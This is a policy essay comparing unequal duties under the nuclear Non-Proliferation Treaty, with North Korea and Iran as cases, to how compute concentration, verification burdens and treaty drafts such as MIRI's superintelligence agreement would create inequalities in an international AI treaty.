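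If enforcement by great powers holds the regime together, quarrels among those powers may damage it more than unequal rules do. Russia and China both voted against reporting Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, and neither was objecting to the NPT's unequal classes of membership, which favour them.

Unequal enforcement is harder to defend than unequal duties, because nobody agreed to it. In a working paper, Kaplow (2015) points out that states punishing nuclear violations nearly always do so at their own discretion. He argues that they consider how likely a violator is to respond and how much harm it would do to let the violation continue. He estimates violators' attitudes from their membership of the various nuclear agreements. Two states could therefore commit the same violation and face different consequences, even if the enforcers were behaving sensibly.

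Kaplow (2014) suggests why this might matter. He argues that compliance changes while a treaty's rules stay the same because governments watch the regime's record. When cooperation depends on others doing their part, past violations by some states make compliance less attractive to the rest. He finds strong support for this in data on nuclear violations. The result is about violations in general, so it doesn't show that resentment of the five nuclear-weapon states makes anyone cheat. It does imply that tolerating a favoured violator harms the regime beyond that one case.

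Kaplow's later book, *Signing Away the Bomb*, is subtitled *The Surprising Success of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. The regime has succeeded for more than fifty years while treating states unequally, though it might have done better had it treated them more equally.

### Would disarmament buy stronger inspections?

The best place to look for damage from unequal treatment is among states that comply with the NPT but refuse to do more. They can express a grievance at little risk by declining the Additional Protocol, because nobody can accuse them of a breach.

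Brazil's 2008 National Defence Strategy said that the country would accept no additions to the Non-Proliferation Treaty's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on disarmament. Egypt has linked its refusal of the Additional Protocol to Israel.

But South Africa, Indonesia, Mexico and Ireland complain just as strongly about the slow pace of disarmament, and all four have the protocol in force. A grievance both groups share cannot by itself explain a refusal. Brazil also has enrichment technology and a naval programme to protect, and Egypt has a regional rival outside the treaty. Resentment probably matters most when a government already has a practical reason to refuse.

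Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012) is the most careful treatment of whether disarmament would win cooperation. He sorts the arguments on both sides into five groups (security, institutions, norms, domestic politics and psychology) and compares how convincing they are. He concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for non-proliferation but will not be enough on their own. This conclusion rests on his assessment of the arguments, and he presents it partly as a guide to the tests that others should run.

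A policy brief from Harvard's Belfer Center sets out two objections. The first is that disarmament makes no difference to proliferation, because other factors drive it. Critics note that the United States and Russia made deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals without any visible rise in support for stricter rules. The second is that disarmament could backfire. If American allies lost confidence in the nuclear weapons that protect them, they might want their own.

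The second objection is that the unequal distribution of nuclear weapons may help keep countries such as Japan and Germany non-nuclear. An article published by the Arms Control Association counts 31 countries under the American "nuclear umbrella", and quotes a US government advisory board that calls this protection the most important reason many allies have not acquired nuclear weapons. American officials have an interest in believing this, but it is hard to dismiss for countries with a nuclear-armed neighbour.

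New Paradigms Forum's *The Incoherence of "Disarmament versus Nonproliferation"* makes the first objection, arguing that American disarmament policy may have improved the atmosphere at review meetings but did not change other governments' stated positions, let alone their conduct. It cites as evidence the Non-Aligned Movement, whose members had recently met in Tehran and endorsed Iran's reading of the NPT.

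That is a fair objection to the view that arms cuts quickly increase support for non-proliferation, but a few years of modest cuts are a poor test of a disarmament promise made in 1968. Governments may also react to whether the cuts look permanent. Scheinman (2021) describes the parties as split into rigid camps over these questions. Because there is no agreed measure of "support for non-proliferation", each camp can easily keep its position.

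Discontented governments have also found a way to protest that leaves existing inspections intact. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2018), at least 122 non-nuclear-weapon states opposed the nuclear powers and their allies in the dispute over disarmament. Many later joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and none left the NPT in the process.

### North Korea: withdrawal with one day's notice

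Almost every non-nuclear-weapon state is bound by the same unequal rules under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Something other than the rules must explain why North Korea did so when the others did not.

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, when it hoped to get power reactors from the Soviet Union. Its safeguards agreement did not enter into force until 1992. Inspectors soon found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it had declared, and the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites. In March 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It cited American and South Korean military exercises and accused IAEA officials of partiality, partly because the IAEA had used American intelligence.

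The NPT allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before the three months were up, after talks with the United States. Under an October 1994 deal, it froze its plutonium plants in return for 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year and a promise of two power reactors.

The deal collapsed eight years later. In October 2002 the United States accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme, and oil deliveries stopped. North Korea restarted its plants and expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the NPT with effect from the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the required three months' notice in 1993. Many governments disagreed and thought it had to give three months' notice again. North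 Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

Unequal duties explain little about North Korea's conduct beyond the wording of its protests. It had cheated before it complained of unequal treatment, and it was willing to freeze its plutonium plants for eight years while it received oil and expected reactors. The treaty's classes did not change in that time, but the exchange with Washington did, and North Korea's fear of attack had grown after President George W. Bush named it as part of an "axis of evil" in January 2002. It may also have wanted weapons throughout and used each dispute as cover.

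The penalty for leaving was also too weak at first to prevent it. The IAEA's Board reported North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions until after the country's first nuclear test, more than three years later. By then North Korea had the weapons it had left the treaty to get, and much harsher sanctions since have not persuaded it to give them up.

### Iran: inside the treaty, closed to inspectors

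Iran has not left the NPT, but since June 2025 it has refused inspectors access to the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the only site inspectors visited in the quarter before the IAEA Board's November 2026 meeting was the undamaged power station at Bushehr.

The missing access matters because, by the IAEA's estimate, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the attacks, as reported in the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month, but they have been unable to verify it since the bombing. The IAEA also does not know the exact location of the enrichment plant at Isfahan, which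 inspectors were due to see for the first time on the day the June 2025 attacks began.

In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss the return of inspectors while the US president was threatening further attacks on its nuclear facilities. It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the Agency to protect confidential data. But it affirmed a "firm commitment" to resume full safeguards once conditions allowed.

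Iran has a practical reason to worry that if it told the IAEA where its enriched uranium was and the information leaked, the uranium could become a target. The United States, Britain, France and Germany, which pressed Iran at the IAEA Board, replied that there was no technical obstacle to inspections and accused it of "stonewalling". They are right that an attack does not cancel a safeguards agreement. But the United States had bombed the sites, and its assurance that inspections are technically possible does not address Iran's fear of being bombed again.

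Secrecy would also suit a government that wanted to keep the option of building weapons. The IAEA has suggested "technical and gradual measures" for bringing inspectors back. Iran could test whether its information stays confidential by first admitting inspectors to a less sensitive site. It has not done so for almost a year and a half, which makes its explanation less convincing.

Iran's debate over withdrawing from the NPT has closely followed the fighting. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war in June, but were exchanging strikes again by early July. Xinhua's *Iran could pull out of NPT, change nuclear doctrine* (2026) reports that on 8 July the spokesman of the Iranian parliament's security committee said leaving the treaty would be an option if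 the United States attacked again.

Lawmakers then submitted a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board by 20 September, according to Iranian state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The IAEA's Board had voted to report Iran to the Security Council eleven days before that date. The deputy speaker promised that parliament would also examine the international implications, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026).

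RIA Novosti reported that lawmakers had registered several bills by 23 November, and that the head of the security committee said parliament could act urgently once the country's leaders agreed. The leaders had not agreed. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council had again tied withdrawal from the NPT to renewed hostilities.

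Iranian officials do complain about unequal treatment. In Press TV's *‘Unmistakable double standard’* (2026), the foreign ministry's spokesman criticised the head of the IAEA for pursuing Iran while failing to address Israel's refusal to join the NPT. The contrast is real, since Israel has nuclear weapons and no inspectors at Dimona. But the security committee's spokesman and the council's secretary both made withdrawal depend on another attack, not on Israel joining or the five nuclear-weapon states disarming.

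Iran's earlier behaviour also supports this view. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, it accepted closer inspection than almost any other state, even though Israel was outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty then too. Iran reduced its cooperation after the United States left the deal and restored sanctions. Security and sanctions therefore explain the timing of Iran's decisions far better than unequal rules do.

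Fear of an imminent attack does not fully explain Iran's debate about leaving the NPT either. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) noted that the US midterm elections appeared to have made a new full-scale attack less likely for now, yet the debate in Tehran remained intense. Some Iranians may have concluded that membership gives them no protection. Inspectors had been visiting the enrichment plants that were bombed, while North Korea, which left the treaty and built weapons, has not suffered a similar attack. For a government that feels threatened, this comparison is probably more persuasive than any complaint about who has to accept safeguards.

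The participation model helps explain why pressure may be becoming less effective. A penalty of 2.5 keeps a state in the treaty only if staying avoids the penalty. If other states already impose that penalty on it as a member, it gains 2.5 by leaving, just as it would with no penalty. The United Nations restored its sanctions on Iran in September 2025, and the United States and Israel have bombed the country while it was a party to the NPT.

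Iran would still have something to lose by leaving the NPT. Leaving would give its enemies a new argument for attacking it, and could embarrass Russia and China, which have defended it on the Board. Russia could keep supplying fuel for Bushehr only under safeguards, because the NPT binds Russia as an exporter. Threatening to leave may also give Iran more leverage in negotiations than leaving would. Further sanctions would do little to strengthen these reasons for staying. Iran would have more reason to stay if it were offered sanctions relief that it could keep only as a member in good standing, together with a credible promise not to attack sites open to inspectors.

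## Where would inequalities arise in an international AI agreement?

No treaty yet requires a state to let inspectors into its data centres. Governments negotiating one today would bargain over a technology that the United States dominates, that runs on chips made in Taiwan, and that nearly everyone uses.

### Who has the chips

Training and running AI models takes compute, the computing power of specialised chips. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China (including the chips China makes itself), and about 18 per cent in all other countries.

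Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. All Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, less than any single top American cloud company, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

The 5 per cent excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. (Researchers use the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia, as a unit of computing power.) The true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million, because much of the evidence consists of interviews, sale contracts and photos that journalists collected.

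Advanced models are divided in much the same way. In a chart that Poleg compiled from Epoch AI's database of notable models, the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. China is unlikely to close the gap soon with its own chips, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. The United States has most of these chips but would need Taiwan and the Netherlands to replace them.

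### Makers, hosts and users

A state's inspection burden would depend heavily on its place in this supply chain.

| Role | Examples | What inspectors might check | Main cost to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes chips, or the machines for making them | Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan | Factory output, sales and shipments | Exposure of trade secrets and customer lists |
| Hosts data centres | United States, China, Malaysia | How many chips are there and what they compute | Exposure of customers' data and government work |
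| Mainly uses AI | Most other states | Perhaps chip imports | Little inspection, but dependence on foreign suppliers |

Chipmakers would be the easiest to inspect because there are so few advanced chip factories. Data center hosts would face more intrusive inspections. Inspectors can count chips without learning anyone's secrets, but to find out whether the chips are training a forbidden model, they need some evidence of what is running on them.

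These roles can also split responsibility for a single machine. Suppose an American company designs a chip, TSMC makes it, an operator installs it in Malaysia, and a Chinese company rents it over the internet. Under nuclear safeguards, the state where the material sits has to account for it. A similar rule for AI would make Malaysia responsible for computations that a foreign customer chose and that Malaysian officials may not be able to see.

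China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the mismatch consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. An inspectorate comparing the two countries' trade records would have questioned Malaysia first, although other countries made the chips and wanted them.

States that mainly use AI would have the opposite problem. They would probably form a large majority of the members, and if each had one vote, they could set strict inspection rules that would barely affect them. India has a similar freedom on the IAEA's Board because it refused the NPT's duties, whereas these states would have it because they had little to inspect. They would still have a good claim to a vote, since a dangerous model could harm people in countries that had no part in building it.

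States that make advanced chips would have an advantage that inspections alone would not remove. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes installing special verification hardware in data centres. It also warns that a supplier could secretly modify the chips it delivers for its own ends. A state that cannot make advanced chips would have to trust equipment from one that can, or find experts able to take it apart.

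### Why the biggest holder has the most to prove

Harack and colleagues list an "asymmetric burden of proof for verifying negative claims" among the challenges of checking an AI agreement. A leaked model could be enough to show that a state broke a ban on training, but to show that it complied, the state has to account for all the chips that could have been used for the training.

The task of accounting for chips grows with a state's compute. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If Epoch AI's national shares apply to that total, the United States has about 12.3 million and China about 1.7 million. If inspectors could account for 99 per cent of the chips in every country, the remaining 1 per cent would be about 123,000 H100-equivalents in the United States, 17,000 in China and 170 in a country with a thousandth of the world's compute. A government could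 train a capable model on 17,000 such chips, but not on 170.

Inspectors would have to account for almost 99.9 per cent of the chips in the United States to leave no more than 17,000 unaccounted for. Equal confidence in every state would therefore require the strictest inspections in the country with the most compute. By contrast, the NPT applies the lightest inspections to the five states with the most weapons expertise.

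The number of sites also matters. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Visiting each one once a year would take nearly twice as many visits as the number of field verifications the IAEA carried out worldwide in 2025. Many contain few or no AI chips, and inspectors would start with the giant ones. But Harack and colleagues make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, inspectors could not safely ignore the small ones.

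The United States would probably also have the most secrets to protect. Harack and colleagues expect armies and intelligence agencies to use AI for sensitive work, and they say the openness needed to prove compliance makes a state less secure. They think states could not verify rules for data-centre computations today but could after about five years of serious effort on tools that protect secrets. Until then, states would have to choose between very intrusive inspections and weak assurance of compliance, and the United States would have a strong interest in accepting weak assurance.

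### The chipmaker without a UN seat

Taiwan would be the hardest state or territory to fit into an AI treaty. It is outside the United Nations, and Beijing would object to its signing a new treaty as a state. But a chip inspectorate with no rights in Taiwan could not count most of the world's advanced chips where they are made.

Inspectors could get some information from outside the chip factory. Nvidia could declare its orders from TSMC, ASML could declare its deliveries of machines, and importing countries could register the chips on arrival. Inspectors could compare these figures much as nuclear inspectors compare the records of two plants. A discrepancy might reveal an undeclared customer, but confirming this would probably require access to the factory's own records.

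Taiwan could also face demanding inspections without having a vote, as it does in the nuclear field. This would matter more for chips because TSMC's manufacturing methods are among the world's most valuable trade secrets, and Taiwan would be unlikely to welcome Chinese inspectors into its factories. Nuclear safeguards agreements let a state object to individual inspectors, and Taiwan would need at least that right.

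International bodies can include Taiwan when their rules do not require members to be states. The World Trade Organization admitted it in 2002 as a "separate customs territory". China had joined a few weeks earlier, so it has accepted this arrangement at least once.

### Rules that already cover some and not others

On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a voluntary AI safety accord at the White House. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) sums up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The first deadlines are at the end of December, by which time the companies are to form safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets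 deadline for external auditor* (2026).

The accord's six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Only Google and Meta are among the five largest owners of compute. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign, although they rent compute to many other developers. The accord may cover the most advanced American models, but a treaty limited to the same companies would miss many of the data centres.

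Washington is considering giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, American companies would have duties that their Chinese competitors do not, and could make the same complaint West Germany and Japan made about nuclear inspections in the 1960s.

The United States and China have begun to talk about shared rules for AI. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its own account, China said AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary said the leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA did not find this in any written statement. Inspectors could not check any of these commitments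 as they stand.

A treaty between the United States and China could cover about 82 per cent of the world's AI compute and let each side inspect the other, as the American and Soviet missile treaties did. Agreeing on limits would be harder. A freeze at current levels would preserve an American lead of about seven to one. An equal ceiling low enough to restrain China would require the United States to switch off most of its chips. China has refused nuclear talks until the United States and Russia make cuts, and it could likewise demand that the United States cut its compute first.

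American export rules reach much further than the accord or the talks. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese developers had been using Nvidia chips in such data centres abroad without importing them. The rule affects data-centre owners in countries that had no part in writing it, because those owners want to keep buying American chips.

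The policy also shows how quickly one government can change such a line. In January 2026 the United States had begun to allow case-by-case sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a slightly newer chip than the H100. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could permit exports of up to one million chips, which would increase China's compute by roughly half from its level at the end of 2025. Within a year, the same government had made it easier for Chinese companies to buy some advanced chips and harder for them to rent others. States that joined an inspection treaty in return for access to chips would want more stable terms.

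### One convention, different duties

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is a binding treaty on AI and human rights, open to states outside Europe. It has no inspectors. Each party chooses a body to oversee its own compliance and reports to a conference of the parties.

Article 3 applies the convention's rules in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private companies, each party declares whether it will apply the same rules or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures", which the convention does not define. A party can change its declaration at any time.

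Two parties could therefore treat the same chatbot company differently, one with enforceable legal duties and the other with much looser measures, and both could comply with the convention. This flexibility made it easier for governments with very different laws to sign, among them the United States and the EU, whose AI Act already binds companies. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) set out the text for the EU to conclude the convention. The Additional Protocol also leads to unequal obligations among non-nuclear-weapon states.

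The convention also excludes national defence, and no party has to apply it to activities that protect its national security. Every party has the same exemption, but it matters far more to the United States than to Iceland, which has no army. The exemption does limited damage in a human rights treaty without inspectors. In an inspection treaty, a government could use it to keep inspectors out of a whole data centre by moving some military work there. The five nuclear-weapon states can similarly decide which of their civilian plants the IAEA may inspect.

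### Forums with many members and little power

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both limited to non-military uses. The panel has 40 experts serving in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country. The General Assembly approved them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The panel assesses evidence and the dialogue lets governments exchange views, but neither can inspect anything or issue binding rules.

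China has promoted a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026).

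China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of 38 founding members to ratify it, and the organisation is still preparing to operate, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China says its priorities are practical cooperation and building AI skills in developing countries. These priorities make the organisation useful to states that mainly use AI, but give it little influence over the states other than China that build the most advanced models.

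Either body would face obstacles in hosting inspections. The UN gives every member state a voice, but the United States, which has most of the compute, voted against its panel. The Shanghai organisation has a willing host in China, but the United States is unlikely to accept inspectors from a body that China founded. Taiwan has no seat in the UN, and Beijing probably would not offer it one in the Shanghai organisation.

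### How far does the nuclear comparison hold?

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear rules are a poor model for AI because AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, depends on no input as controllable as enriched uranium or plutonium, and gains strategic value by degrees. By contrast, a state either has a nuclear weapon or does not, and even an old, crude one changes how other states treat it.

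Chip controls have left China with only about a seventh as much compute as the United States, at least for now, even though smuggled chips make up about a third of China's total. The article therefore goes too far in citing smuggling as evidence that governments cannot control chips well. Its stronger point is that developers keep finding ways to get better results from fewer resources. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, which matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model.

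Copying is a bigger problem for inspectors than smuggling. A country that hands over 25 kg of highly enriched uranium has 25 kg less, and an inspector can notice the loss in its accounts. Copying a trained model leaves the original intact, so the accounts show no loss. Material accounting could therefore work for chips but not for models, and a state with very little compute of its own could suddenly have an advanced model.

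The copied model would still need chips to run on. One instance might run in a small data centre, but running a million takes a great deal of compute. Chip counts are therefore still a fair guide to how widely a state can use AI, though they become less reliable each year because the same amount of compute can run more agents. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

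Fixed classes like the NPT's look unworkable for AI because computing power is growing so quickly. The NPT's cut-off date has lasted nearly sixty years partly because so few states have built a bomb since. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, a state buying a tenth as much as the leader would reach the leader's present level in two and a half years. A permanent list of "AI powers" would soon leave out states with more compute than the original members had when they signed. A fixed compute threshold would gradually bring in states, and eventually small companies, that nobody had meant to inspect closely. Both would need regular revision, which the privileged states could block if they had a veto like the one in the NPT's amendment rules.

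The AI Frontiers article recommends learning from alternatives such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, which set common standards for technologies that nearly every country uses. Their membership is also unequal, since Taiwan belongs to neither.

### What would a state gain by leaving?

North Korea left the NPT and built a small nuclear arsenal that probably protects it from attack. A state with little compute could expect much less from leaving an AI agreement. It would be free to train models, but these would be behind other countries' models and, though still useful, would not deter an invasion. It might also lose its supply of chips.

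The United States would have the most to gain from defecting, so under the participation model it would need the largest penalty. It would also be the hardest state to penalise, because it already hosts most of the compute and its companies design most of the chips. Other members would struggle to punish it without help from Taiwan and the Netherlands.

Leaving the agreement could also be dangerous. Harack and colleagues warn that when one state seeks greater relative power, others may consider a preventive war to stop it. A government that withdrew to build larger data centres could not easily hide them, because satellites can detect the buildings and their power supplies. Rivals might attack before the AI models trained there gave it any protection. But staying in would not guarantee safety either, since Israel and the United States bombed Iran while it was a party to the NPT.

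Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could make leaving an agreement much more attractive. A June 2025 article in AI Frontiers accepted that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, but called the idea ambiguous and unproven. AI has advanced so much since then that the possibility deserves more weight. If a government believed it was a few months from such an advantage, the usual penalties would look small. Its rivals would have the same reason to leave first, even if they only suspected its plans.

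A state that left could also keep much of what it had gained as a member. The IAEA's Board can ask a country that breaks its agreement to return nuclear material the Agency supplied, and inspectors can weigh what comes back. But a country that returned a shared AI model could keep a copy, and inspectors could not easily tell.

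## How do existing AI treaty proposals assign seats and duties?

Researchers and campaigners have written several plans for an AI treaty, which differ most over who should run it. The plans can be compared on five questions: who may join, whether duties differ by class of member, who governs, what happens to non-parties, and how the rules change.

The most complete text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. Its fifteen articles draw on the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the American-Soviet arms treaties.

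### One set of limits, two kinds of member

The draft limits training by counting floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, written consent from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
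| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the first limit and two years to reach the ban. Owners of larger clusters would have 120 days to place them in declared facilities that inspectors monitor. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about three times as much computation as the ban would allow.

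These limits are the same for every party, but only the United States and China have the power to approve training. Suppose a Brazilian university wants to train a language model for two weeks on 16 H100s. That is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, so an American and a Chinese inspector would have to come to the laboratory and agree in writing, and either could refuse. American and Chinese developers would need the same two approvals. But if China blocked American projects without good reason, the United States could block Chinese ones in return. Brazil could not retaliate this way because it would have no power over approvals.

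The United States and China would also do much of the verifying. Each would run its own verification effort using its intelligence services and would receive everything the treaty's technical body learns, unfiltered. Their officials would interview researchers and could place auditors in high-risk organisations. In exchange, only members of the governing council would pay towards the regular budget, so at first the two countries would fund everyone's inspections.

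The date the agreement takes effect creates a less visible inequality. Companies could keep running models trained before then, however large, but nobody could train a new one above the ceiling. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it. Other parties would have no right to use these models without their owners' permission. This resembles the NPT's cut-off date but is milder, because developers have released many of the models for anyone to download.

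Models have become far more capable since the institute chose these figures. Scher and colleagues warn that limits on training are no longer enough once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe just by being run. A treaty drafted today might therefore have to restrict the old models too, which would reduce this advantage but require more invasive inspections.

Inspectors may also treat some data centres differently from others. Military and intelligence sites could admit fewer foreigners and rely more on automated checks. The drafters concede that this might damage the agreement if states thought it unfair. The arrangement would favour the countries with the most secret computing, which are probably the ones other members would most want to check.

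### A council of two

The United States and China are the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement by consensus. The Council appoints the head of the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips and updates the detailed rules, and either country can veto that body's decisions. Other powerful states, or states with leverage over AI development, may be added, but this is left to negotiation.

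Other parties have a smaller role. Each has a representative in the division that decides which AI research to restrict, and each is invited to a review conference every three years. The Council can also let selected parties join its debates without voting, as the IAEA's Board did with Ghana and Tunisia in 1962.

Consensus matters most when a Council member is under suspicion. Any party can request a challenge inspection, and if the whole Council agrees, the host must open the site within 24 hours. The United States and China could therefore each block an inspection on their own territory. The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model, but that treaty lets an inspection go ahead unless its council votes to stop it.

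Finding that a party has broken the agreement requires the same consensus. The United States and China would have to rely on their own intelligence about each other. They could send inspectors to any third country up to 20 times a year, and that country could reject individual inspectors but not the visit.

### Joining, and the problem of Taiwan

The draft aims for worldwide membership but has no article on accession. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls it a bilateral agreement that other nations would join later, so most states would be accepting a finished text.

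Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, might not be able to join at all. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound and admit inspectors, as it does in the nuclear field. But Article I reserves AI chips, and the means of making them, for parties to the agreement wherever these could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Because it makes no exception for a territory that cooperates without joining, Article I, read literally, would forbid TSMC to make the chips that the rest of the agreement is meant to track. Negotiators could add a one-sentence exception, but Beijing would have to accept it.

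### What outsiders would face

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties. They would also need permission to sell non-parties any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better, including the processors in modern phones. Non-parties could still rent computing power in a member's monitored data centre, although members could ban this too.

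Article XII allows parties to take "Protective Actions", including sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres, when there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they should first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. A state that attacks must explain its purpose publicly, minimise harm to civilians and stop once the threat has ended. Other parties promise not to retaliate.

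This article could apply to non-parties that do not intend to build superintelligence, because Article II assumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build it. A non-party that trained a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 could therefore be attacked for breaking a limit it had never accepted. The NPT, by comparison, does not authorise attacks on non-parties such as India.

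The Council reviews each strike afterwards. Because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against its own strike. The draft bases the right to strike on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments would deny that a training run is an armed attack.

### Changing the rules, and leaving

Only the Council can amend the agreement. Other parties see the proposed amendments and may suggest their own, but amendments take effect without their votes. The United States and China could impose amendments as well as block them, whereas the five nuclear-weapon states under the NPT can only block them.

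The head of the technical body can tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. This would help the agreement keep up with the technology, which is hard to do with a fixed treaty text.

A party that dislikes a change can leave on 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. Article XII still applies to it afterwards. For Malaysia, leaving would mean losing its AI data centres. The same terms bind the United States, but it is hard to see who would enforce them against it.

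### The fifteen-seat council it replaced

Two months earlier, the institute had published a more conventional plan to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Under Article III of that plan, an International Superintelligence Agency would hold a conference at least once a year, with one vote for each party. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have permanent seats on a 15-member council, and the conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats divided by region. All parties would pay, on a scale based on the UN's.

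No member of this council has a veto. A majority can order a challenge inspection, so eight votes would be enough to send inspectors into the United States or China. This checks the power of the strongest states and is probably the hardest provision for them to accept.

The choice of permanent members makes less sense. Britain, France and Russia get seats because they were on the winning side in 1945, while the Netherlands and Japan, which supply essential chipmaking equipment, would have to stand for election. The November draft solves this by removing all members except the two leading AI powers. Scher and colleagues say an agreement is most responsive and flexible when few parties have to approve changes. That is true, but a council of five or seven could also act quickly.

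### What 2026 has added

The later versions keep the two-member core. According to the institute's May 2026 summary, the Council consists "initially and perhaps ultimately" of the United States and China, which sounds less open to expansion than the original commentary. A conference version that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published in July 2026 still describes a coalition led by the same two states.

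The agreement has no end date, and the drafters only list conditions that might justify lifting it, such as a long record of success in making AI systems safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that how such agreements end has received little attention. He imagines one signed by the NATO states and China, with a single ceiling on training compute. After a fixed period, an organisation created at the start would set the conditions for further AI development. Raising the ceiling would still benefit members unequally, since only those with enough chips could use the extra allowance.

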